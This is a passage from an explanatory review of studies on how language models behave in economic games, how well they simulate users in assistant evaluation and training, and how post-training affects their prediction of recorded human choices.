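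Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort thousands of these explanations by type. Among the models whose groups grew more cooperative, 91.5 per cent of the explanations for contributions cited cooperation, compared with 28.1 per cent for o1-mini. But 84.5 per cent of the cooperative models' explanations also mentioned increasing the agent's own payoff, so they often described the assistants as maximisers too. The explanations may not reflect what produced the models' choices, and GPT-4o was sorting some of its own answers.

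### Adding reasoning to the same model

Llama and o1-mini differ in much more than reasoning, because different companies built them from different data. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested a single model, GPT-4o, in one round of a public-goods game and varied only how much it reasoned before answering.

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a game in which each of four players had 100 points and could keep or contribute all of them. The game doubled the contributions and split them equally among the players, so each contributor got back only 50 points from their own contribution. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again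 cut cooperation by a similar amount.

Some of this may have happened because the model treated self-interest as part of reasoning. In one trial with five steps, the last step was to consider the uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The prompt had not told the model to pursue its own interest, so the model added that goal when it had to produce an analysis.

Li and Shirado then compared assistants with reasoning models from the same company, or with the same model in reasoning mode. The table shows how many times each model contributed in 100 trials. It also gives results from the dictator game, in which a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none and cannot influence the decision.

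| Assistant → reasoning version | Contributed to the public good | Average gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 41.0 → 32.1 |

Every reasoning version was less generous than its assistant version, but the size of the change varied widely. Claude contributed in 93 trials with its reasoning mode on. DeepSeek-V3, without a reasoning mode, contributed in only 23 trials and cooperated in only 3 of 100 trials in the prisoner's dilemma, so assistants aren't always cooperative either. These differences make it hard to conclude that reasoning itself leads to free-riding. How a company trains its models to reason probably matters too.

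Li and Shirado suggest that assistants learn to be generous from human raters, which fits what is known about how developers train assistants. They also suggest that the reasoning models' greed may come partly from techniques that researchers developed for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This explanation is much more speculative, and they present it only as a possibility.

People may also cooperate less after more thought. The paper's title comes from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who found that people who decided faster in a public-goods game were more likely to cooperate. Other researchers dispute this interpretation. If it is right, GPT-4o changed in the same direction as people do when it reasoned for longer, but not necessarily by a similar amount. Its fall from 96 per cent to 33 per cent is very large.

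### Gifts, refusals and punishment

In the dictator game, the assistants split points more evenly than people do. GPT-4o gave away half of its points in 99 per cent of trials. In Falk's summary of the human experiments, people most often give nothing, and a second cluster gives half. GPT-4o's choices almost all match that second cluster.

DeepSeek-R1 has the opposite problem. Its average gift of 27.6 points lies between the two human clusters, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 4.2 points, so at most 2 trials in 100 could have ended with a gift of zero and at most 3 with a gift of half or more. A population of such agents could have a believable average even though hardly any of them did what people most often do.

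Language models also differ from people in the ultimatum game, where a responder can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing. Li and Shirado asked each model for the lowest offer it would accept out of 100 points. GPT-4o's average answer was 10 and o1's was 7. Human responders usually refuse offers that low. Only DeepSeek-R1's answer, 22, was near the point where people start refusing most offers, although it was among the least cooperative models in the other games.

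GPT-4o punished mistreatment of a stranger far more often than mistreatment of itself. In one game, after learning that its partner had failed to return a favour, it gave up 6 points to take 30 from that partner in 13 of 100 trials. When one stranger had taken points from another, it gave up 6 points to punish in 98 trials. Inequity aversion, Fehr and Schmidt's idea that people dislike unequal payoffs, does not easily explain this pattern, because a player who envies the winner has more reason to punish after losing points to him than after watching someone else lose them. The pattern looks more like the behaviour of an assistant that defends other people but tolerates bad treatment itself, though the two prompts behind it also differ in other ways.

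Reasoning did not have a consistent effect on punishment. o1 punished less than GPT-4o in both of these games. DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 when a stranger was the victim, but less often when it was the victim itself.

Li and Shirado also had mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public-goods game. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o initially contributed about 95 per cent of the time and o1 about 20 per cent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, until the group settled below 50 per cent. Both models responded to what the others did, as many people do in these games. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

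### How many steps ahead?

Social dilemmas test how much a player will give up for others, while other games test how far a player reasons about what someone else is thinking. In the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

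Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects that asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. No request is the best reply to itself, so in equilibrium players choose at random among several requests. Asking for 20 always pays 20, and asking for a smaller number *x* pays *x* + 20 × P(the other asks for *x* + 1) on average. For 19 to pay 20 on average as well, there must be a 5 per cent chance that the other player asks for 20. The same reasoning gives 10 per cent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16, which leaves 25 per cent for 15. Rational players would therefore ask for 15 or 16 half the time, but most of the people in the original experiment asked for 17, 18 or 19.

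In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave this game to a range of language models. Nearly every method they tried failed to reproduce the distribution of human requests. The reasons for failure were hard to predict and included the language of the prompt and the role it gave the model. Correcting for one known bias would therefore not be enough to make these models usable in place of people.

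*The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses a two-player version of the game in which the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The lower guess always wins, because the target for guesses *a* and *b* is (*a* + *b*)/3, which is below their midpoint. No guess can do better than 0, but only 12 per cent of students and 38 per cent of experts in the human data picked it.

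The researchers tried increasingly elaborate instructions on two Claude models, from a bare description of the game to a full biography. Some versions also had the model ask itself what a person like it would do in such a situation, an approach that Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues prefer to payoff maximisation. With the most elaborate version, the smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost exactly matched people's average depth of reasoning. Added detail had the opposite effect on the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was further from people overall. A prompt that makes one model behave more like people can therefore fail on another model from the same company.

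### Human totals from less human individuals

Most of these studies compare averages, but *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) also examines individual behaviour. It recreates a large human experiment in which each person played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours on a network, choosing one action per round for all of them. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and players earned nothing from any other outcome.

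The researchers tested nine models that anyone can download and found that cooperation varied widely between them. They chose a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the human data. Cooperation among its agents fell after the first few rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. Like people, the agents cooperated about equally on a regular grid and on a network where some players had many more neighbours than others.

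On the grid, people cooperated 36.8 per cent of the time and the agents 29.1 per cent, even though the researchers had selected the model for its fit. The model matched individual differences much less closely. People's personal rates of cooperation had a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the agents. If every agent had made 50 independent decisions with the same 29.1 per cent chance of cooperating, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The agents on the grid may therefore have had hardly any lasting differences between them.

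On the uneven network, the agents' spread was 14.8 points, close to the human figure of 15.8. Some of that spread may have come from the network, because agents with two neighbours and agents with 16 were in very different situations. When the researchers reshuffled the connections every round, the agents' spread fell well below the human figure on both networks.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found that the agents responded to their neighbours' previous choices differently from people. They then replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, because some of the original participants may have done the same. The simulation then matched the human results better in some respects, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's. A simulation like this might be good enough to forecast total cooperation on a similar network. It would poorly predict the effects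 of changing the network or the information players receive, because those effects would depend on how individuals respond.

### Prompts, wording and textbook games

People in these experiments play for money, but a language model gets nothing from winning tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, to see what they would do by default. However, the prompt for choosing a group ended with an instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy". A model could reasonably take that as a request for the textbook answer, which in a public-goods game is to free-ride. If o1-mini took it that way, it was solving a textbook problem, which the researchers hadn't intended.

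The wording of the prompt also made some difference. A second version described the agents as members of a community who invested in a shared project, in either an "Independent" or an "Accountable" group. The proportion of o1-mini's choices that counted as free-riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that its basic behaviour did not change. This is fair in that o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama, but its free-riding fell by a third in what was supposed to be the same game. The new version changed more than the story, because it also told agents that their success depended on how well the group collaborated and suggested that they think about the community as well as themselves. With only one run, chance could also explain some of the drop.

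Models may also recognise the games. Public-goods games and prisoner's dilemmas are common in textbooks, and the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach appeared in *Science* long before these models were trained. An agent's choice of the group with sanctions in the first round might reflect the published result, while a decision to contribute nothing might reflect a chapter about Nash equilibrium. Either would be recall rather than a social disposition. To reduce this risk, Li and Shirado did not tell their models in advance that the game would be repeated, and Trencsenyi and colleagues added a disguised version of the guessing game.

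Recall of textbooks can't easily explain every result, though. GPT-4o was presumably trained on the same textbooks in both cases, but it gave opposite answers with and without its 15 reasoning steps. The reasoning may have made it more likely to use what it had learned from them.

All the models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* and in Li and Shirado's study now have successors. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, along with 50 people. Their 24 games include a public-goods game, but they didn't repeat either of the 2025 experiments. They scored each player's actions, reasoning and messages separately, and used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, to judge the reasoning.

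In the public-goods game, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 87 out of 100 for its actions and its reasoning-focused version scored 89. Their messages scored 82 and 71. These scores show no collapse like the one between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in Li and Shirado's data, but they combine several measures, so they don't show how often either model contributed. Across all the games, the best models achieved better results than people, but people were more consistent in what they did, thought and wrote. The 2025 findings on free-riding may therefore not hold for current models, but results from newer models give some support to the broader criticism that models don't behave like people.

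The 2025 results are limited in a more basic way, because neither Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues nor Li and Shirado asked their models to play as a person would. They measured what the models do by default, which matters for anyone who plans to let such agents share resources or negotiate. A model that free-rides when asked for the best strategy might still, if prompted to, predict well what a particular person would do. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did give their agents three different personas, with little effect on the results.

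## Assistants asked to play the user

The models in the economic games played as themselves. To test an assistant, developers often tell a language model to act as a customer, or as someone with a question, and talk to the assistant. A model in this role is called a user simulator.

Developers simulate users because an assistant's answer to one question shows little about how it handles a conversation. People leave things out, change their minds and give very short replies, so the assistant has to ask or guess. Hiring people for these conversations is slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid $5 to $7 for each conversation with a person and about 10 cents for each simulated one.

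Developers usually simulate a user by prompting an existing assistant to play one. This might mislead them, because assistant training rewards clear, complete and cooperative writing. The simulated user may state its request precisely, answer every question and accept whatever it is offered. An assistant that does well with such a user might do much worse with a person who types "bill thing again, fix it" and gets annoyed when asked which bill.

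### Training a model on the user's half

Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, specifically to write the user's side of a conversation. They started with a base model, Llama 3, and trained it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. Before training, they removed near-duplicates, because one prompt template alone appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. They used 343,951 of the remaining conversations for training and others for testing, with no user in both sets.

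Developers usually train an assistant to produce the assistant's messages. Naous and colleagues swapped the roles. Suppose Ben asks ChatGPT for a restaurant, gets a list, asks about Mondays, gets an answer and leaves. His conversation becomes three training samples:

| What the model sees | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|
| Ben's intent | "cheap places to eat near me" |
| The intent, his first message and the reply | "any open mondays" |
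| The intent and the whole conversation | A marker that ends the conversation |

A conversation with *K* exchanges therefore gives *K* + 1 samples, and the full training set had 1,047,930 samples. The end marker matters because people usually stop typing when they have what they want or have given up.

The intent is a short summary of what the user wanted, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the whole conversation. Ben's might be that he wants restaurant recommendations, with no mention of prices or Mondays. Without an intent to give the simulator, researchers couldn't steer it towards a task they wanted to test. If the intent contained every detail, the simulator could just repeat it. With a vague intent, the simulator has to choose the details and the wording.

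### Predicting what users type

Naous and colleagues first measured how well each model predicted real users' messages. They used perplexity, which for *N* pieces of text is

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁*, …, *xᵢ₋₁*))

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each piece *xᵢ* that a user wrote, given everything before it. A model that gives every piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a few pieces with very low probabilities can raise it a lot. If a model gives nine pieces in ten a probability of 1/4 and the tenth a probability of one in a million, its perplexity is about 14 instead of 4.

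The table shows the results when the models were given the intent. PRISM is a collection of 8,011 conversations that were not used to train UserLM.

| Model | WildChat test conversations | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 29.09 | 53.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 16.08 | 20.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 10.33 |
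| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 |

UserLM-8b predicted users best by a wide margin, even on PRISM. But the instruction-tuned models beat the untuned base models in all four comparisons, which suggests that assistant training does not simply move a model away from how users write.

Naous and colleagues still argue that a base model is the better starting point for a simulator. When they gave an instruction-tuned Llama the same training on user messages, an AI-text detector rated its messages 57 per cent likely to be human on average, compared with 80 per cent for UserLM-8b, which started from a base model. The instruction-tuned version was, however, slightly better at staying in role and keeping to its intent.

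The scores of untuned models also depend heavily on the set-up. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 7.71 for the untuned Llama 3 8B on WildChat conversations, where Naous and colleagues got 48.13. After training on user messages, the model's perplexity was 4.06, close to UserLM-8b's. Training therefore cut perplexity by about half in Suh, Raj and colleagues' study and by about nine-tenths in Naous and colleagues'. Both teams gave the model an intent, so that can't explain the gap, though they prepared their data separately. These figures are weak evidence on whether assistant training makes models less like people. Binz and colleagues test that question with recorded choices from psychology experiments.

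### Staying in character

Naous and colleagues also tested whether the simulators stayed in role and kept to their intent during a conversation. In the role test, the simulator asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the simulator for the answer. The simulator failed if it tried to give one. In the intent test, the assistant did not answer a question and suggested a different topic.

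| Test (per cent) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 66 | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Overlap of wording with the intent | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 0 | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| Stays in role | 80 | 39 | 94 | Not measured |
| Keeps to its intent | 89 | 71 | 95 | Not measured |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did | 15 | 1 | 64 | Not applicable |

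(The last row is an F1 score, which is high only if the simulator catches most of the real endings and rarely stops at other times.)

GPT-4o answered its own question in 61 per cent of the conversations and almost never ended one at the right point. It also let the assistant change the subject in 29 per cent of cases, which fits the agreeableness that other researchers report when groups of models talk to each other.

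The scores for role and intent have no human comparison, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more human behaviour. A real person might guess when asked, or decide the other topic sounds more interesting. The detector also specialises in detecting assistant writing, so UserLM-8b's 80 per cent mainly shows that it doesn't write like an assistant.

Naous and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that better assistants make worse simulators. Within this table, the evidence for it comes from GPT-4o and its smaller version, and from a pair of instruction-tuned Llama models. In each pair, the larger model actually did better on three of the six measures, though some of the differences are tiny. (Naous and colleagues count two for GPT-4o and one for Llama.)

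*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that compared 31 simulators with people, supports a weaker claim. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the more capable ones tended to simulate users better, but in other model families capability did not reliably predict how well a model simulated users. A developer therefore can't assume that the best assistant will be the best simulated user, but has no reason to choose a bad assistant for the role.

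### A realistic user or a poor one?

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 tasks, each either a maths word problem or a short Python program, and ran ten conversations per task with each simulator. GPT-4o's success rate was 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that UserLM-8b, the more realistic user, exposed weaknesses in the assistant that the cooperative GPT-4o user had hidden.

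However, no people attempted these tasks, so nobody knows which score is closer to what real users would get. A simulator that communicates badly would also lower the score.

Most of the drop came from maths, where GPT-4o's success fell from 85 to 46 per cent, compared with a fall from 70 to 63 per cent in programming. These figures imply that maths made up about a third of the tasks but about 70 per cent of the drop. When GPT-4o played the user in the maths conversations, it passed on 97 per cent of the information in the problem, while UserLM-8b passed on 77 per cent. Every piece was needed for the solution, so an assistant could not reliably solve a problem if the user left one out.

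UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't in the original task in 44 per cent of its conversations, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o. It might insist on a particular function name or ban a built-in function. People do this too, but the researchers checked the programs against the original task, so an assistant could have failed for obeying a new demand.

The researchers also filtered UserLM-8b's messages, because the raw output wasn't good enough for the experiment. They discarded any message of more than 25 words, since longer ones tended to give away the whole problem. They also stopped the model from ending conversations, repeating itself word for word or opening with "I", "You" or "Here". The length limit makes sense for studying conversations in which users reveal a task bit by bit, as the researchers wanted to do, but a real user with a maths problem might well paste in the whole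 thing. Some of the difficulty therefore came from the filter rather than from what UserLM-8b had learned about people.

### Profiles of particular users

Prompted assistants might simulate people better if they knew more about the people they were simulating. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. In each conversation, one person worked with one assistant on a maths problem or on a document such as an email or story. GPT-4o then played the same users on the same tasks.

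With a basic prompt that let it reason before each message, GPT-4o wrote about 90 words per message in the maths conversations, while people wrote 16. The researchers then gave it profiles with details such as how thoroughly a person answered questions, how good their grammar was and how long their messages were. With the best type of profile for maths, the average message fell to 24 words.

Dou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the assistants that people rated highly would also get high ratings from GPT-4o after simulated conversations. They compared the two sets of ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the assistants are in the same order in both sets and 0 if the orders are unrelated. To reduce noise, they averaged the ratings within 27 groups, such as one assistant's conversations about the hardest maths problems. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77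 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

These gains are useful to a developer who wants to rank assistants cheaply. But GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same human conversation it then simulated. Some versions of the profile included how well the person understood each concept. The experiment shows that a prompted assistant can imitate a user whose conversation is already on record, which is easier than predicting how a new user will behave.

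More detailed profiles didn't always help. For maths, a description of how the person interacted worked better than the full profile, and GPT-4o followed fewer of the instructions about interaction as the profiles got longer. Group averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Two people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant gave different ratings 78.5 per cent of the time.

### Simulated and real customers

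Many developers test customer-service agents with τ-bench, a set of airline and shopping tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer instead, and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8 per cent.

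The simulators were more polite and wordier than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, while people were polite in 15 per cent of theirs. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. The simulators also gave more generous ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

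Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into a score out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

| Simulator | Similarity to people |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (the best of the 31) | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 62.0 |

UserLM-8b included nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers in each message as people did, although in maths it had revealed too little. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's trouble following complex instructions rather than to realism. This makes it more plausible that poor communication also explains part of the drop to 57.4 per cent.

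UserLM-8b was trained on one-sentence intents and everyday chats, though, so the detailed instructions in τ-bench put it at a disadvantage. The human participants were paid to play a role, so they may have been more patient than a customer whose own flight was at stake. Several of the measures rely on word lists, which can miss the tone of a message.

Better prompting didn't fix the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people had behaved in their study, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Dou and colleagues had more success with profiles of particular users, perhaps because a general description of human habits leads a model to exaggerate them.

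A single simulated customer can also hide differences between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used three tasks at each of six levels of the agent's success with a simulated customer, from 0 to 100 per cent, so the simulated average was 50 per cent by design. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with White American speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated average, but only 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

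Even in the first group, where the results matched, errors had cancelled each other out. With American participants as a whole, the agent solved 30.8 per cent of the tasks it had never solved with the simulator, but only 39 per cent of those it had solved in three of five attempts. Chance explains some of this, because each task had only five simulated attempts. An agent that solves a task 20 per cent of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

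The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake a gap of that size for an improvement in the agent.

### Assistants trained with simulated users

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants. Suh and colleagues tested whether the choice of simulator affects how well the trained assistant works with people. They trained copies of one small assistant, each against a different simulator. Other language models scored the conversations, and each copy learned from its scores.

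All four simulators came from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers prompted three of them to play the user and trained the fourth further on users' messages from WildChat, much as Naous and colleagues had done. They then compared each trained assistant with the original on WildBench, where language models judge the assistant's next reply in 1,024 real conversations.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the original assistant |
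|---|---|
| Prompted to play the user | 55.4% |
| Prompted, with a real user's first message | 59.9% |
| Prompted, with a real first message and a persona | 61.3% |
| Trained on users' messages, with a real first message | 68.4% |

Real first messages and personas such as "be impatient" helped, but training on human data helped more. The gap widened with larger models. Using newer and larger models for the persona version did not significantly improve the assistant, but training a 32-billion-parameter simulator on users' messages raised the win rate to 75 per cent.

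Suh and colleagues also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one each time. People preferred the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator to the original assistant 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the human-data simulator to the original 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the prompted simulator 57.3 per cent of the time.

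The assistant trained with the basic prompted user simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator, but 72.9 with the simulator trained on human data. The assistant trained with the human-data simulator scored 88.7 with the prompted simulator and 82.5 with the human-data one. The first assistant's drop resembles the result in Overcooked, where self-play agents scored well with copies of themselves and badly with people.

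Training on human data may not explain the whole gap in the test with people, because the basic prompted simulator made up its own first messages while the human-data simulator started from real ones. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the human-data simulator still won 60 per cent of comparisons against one whose prompted simulator had real first messages. But WildBench takes its conversations from WildChat, which also supplied the human-data simulator's training data, so the benchmark may favour that simulator. The benefit may also be limited to open-ended tasks. On WildBench's maths and programming questions, using the human-data simulator instead of the basic prompted one made no significant difference.

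It is also unclear whether the human-data simulator helped because it was realistic or because it was varied. Strouse and colleagues' Overcooked agent learned to work with people by training with a pool of artificial partners that weren't modelled on people. Suh and colleagues added some variety with personas, which closed only part of the gap, but they did not try a large pool of very different artificial users.

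Their best simulators had all been instruction-tuned assistants before they learned from users' messages. Assistant training therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to play the user, although prompting alone was not enough.

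## Psych-201: how assistant training changes the prediction of human choices

Suh and colleagues' results don't show how assistant training changed their simulators. Finding out requires comparing how well the same model predicts recorded human behaviour before and after post-training. Binz and colleagues made this comparison in May 2026 with Psych-201, a collection of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments.

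Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for a real English word and another for a made-up one. A language model reads the transcript up to a response and assigns probabilities to what might come next. Binz and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to the person's actual response. Unlike the models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which made their own choices, these models predict a person's choices.

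The main comparison covers Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, three model families whose developers publish both base and post-trained versions. Outside researchers can't run the same test on models such as GPT or Claude, because the base versions aren't public.

### Scoring a prediction

The score is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over *N* responses:

NLL = −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(*rᵢ* | everything before *rᵢ*)

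Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the response *rᵢ*, and lower scores are better. The perplexity that Naous and colleagues used for UserLM-8b comes from the same kind of average.

Suppose 70 per cent of people choose A and the rest choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.70 scores, on average,

−(0.7 × log 0.70 + 0.3 × log 0.30) = 0.61

A model that gives A a probability of 0.95 scores 0.93. Both models give A the higher probability, and both would be right about 70 people in 100. But the second model gave B a probability of only 0.05, so it incurs a large penalty for the 30 people who chose B. Giving each option a probability of 0.5 would have produced a better score of 0.69.

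The best model on Psych-201 was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, with an average score of 1.557. A model that gave every response a probability of about 21 per cent would get the same score. This figure can't be compared directly with a coin toss, because many experiments offered more than two options and some asked people to type whatever word came to mind.

### Too certain, or wrong about the favourite?

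Post-training could worsen this score just by making a model more certain, as in the example. If that were the only change, the model would still give the same options the highest probability, and its accuracy would stay the same. But in experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models were also less accurate, so they must sometimes have given the highest probability to an option that people chose less often.

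Greater certainty therefore can't be the only cause, though it may still account for much of the gap. The two faults need different remedies. If a model gives A a probability of 0.95, flattening its probabilities brings its score down towards 0.61. But a model that gives A only 0.30 scores 0.95, and flattening can't bring that below the 0.69 of a coin toss.

Training on human ratings could cause both faults at once. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, point out that such training, with its usual penalty for straying from the earlier model, pushes a model towards

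π(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) · exp(*r*(*a*) / β)

where π₀ is the earlier model's probability for an answer, *r* is the answer's score for approval and β is the size of the penalty. This is the formula behind piKL, the Diplomacy method, with raters' approval in place of payoff.

Suppose 60 per cent of people retaliate after a betrayal and the rest forgive, and a base model has learned these proportions. Forgiveness scores 1 for approval, retaliation scores 0, and β is 0.5. Retaliation keeps its weight of 0.6, while the weight of forgiveness rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × *e*² = 2.96. The trained model therefore gives retaliation a probability of only 17 per cent. It gives forgiveness, the less common response, 83 per cent, which is higher than the 60 per cent the base model gave retaliation.

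### How large the effect is

Binz and colleagues measure the gap between each base model and its post-trained version with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. They calculated *d* for each experiment and averaged the results, which gave 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. Rater approval is unlikely to explain the reasoning models' gap, because reasoning training rewards correct answers. Binz and colleagues suggest that this training overwrites the rules of thumb and biases that base models pick up from human writing.

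By the usual convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so all three effects fall below "small". If the scores followed bell curves, a *d* of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the instruction-tuned model was worse than a random score from the base model about 53 per cent of the time.

The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, so the effect is more consistent than it appears from that figure. Some responses are harder than others for any model to predict, which widens the spread of the scores, so even a consistent disadvantage can produce a small *d*.

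The format of the prompts doesn't explain the gap either. Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, which marks who is speaking. Binz and colleagues left the template out of the main comparison, and when they added it, the instruction-tuned models did worse.

The gap has also grown with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean newer assistants predict people worse than older ones. The trend also comes from one company's models, and other developers may train theirs differently.

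### Few of the tasks are social

Psych-201 covers learning, gambling and language much more than how people treat each other. It adds roughly 110 datasets to its predecessor, Psych-101. Binz and colleagues label seven of these as economic games and two as moral judgement. Far more cover how one person learns which option gives the highest reward, or how people interpret words.

The gap is also smallest in economic games. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports averages from the study's chart of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning tasks and 0.18 for psycholinguistics. On this evidence alone, the critique of assistants would be weakest for economic games, where it is supposed to apply most.

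Shapira and colleagues tested social behaviour more directly, with 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In the bargaining games, players took turns proposing how to split a sum that shrank over time. In the persuasion games, a buyer decided whether to believe a seller who profited from every sale. The repeated games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options.

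The researchers compared models in pairs and counted which one's predictions correlated better with people's choices, leaving out pairs in which neither model did well. They ran the same comparison on single-round games and on choices between lotteries.

| Human decisions | Pairs won by the base model | Pairs won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
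| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-round two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained models won 61 comparisons and lost 32, but from the second round on they won 4 and lost 82. Prompts that asked the models to predict what a person would do, or that described a selfish or emotional player, made little difference.

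Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches a model how people ought to behave. This helps in one-round games because people's choices in them are fairly close to a Nash equilibrium, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to it than the base models'. Once players share a history, they reward, retaliate and adjust to each other, and the base models predict this better. In the restaurant example, an assistant might predict a first dinner between strangers well but do badly at predicting what Ann does after Ben has avoided paying twice.

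The size of the advantage varied by game, which a count of wins doesn't show. In bargaining, the base model's correlation was typically higher by 0.22 to 0.36, depending on model size, but in the repeated two-player games it was higher by only 0.04 to 0.11. The people in these experiments were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it, and might have retaliated differently against a human opponent who retaliated in turn.

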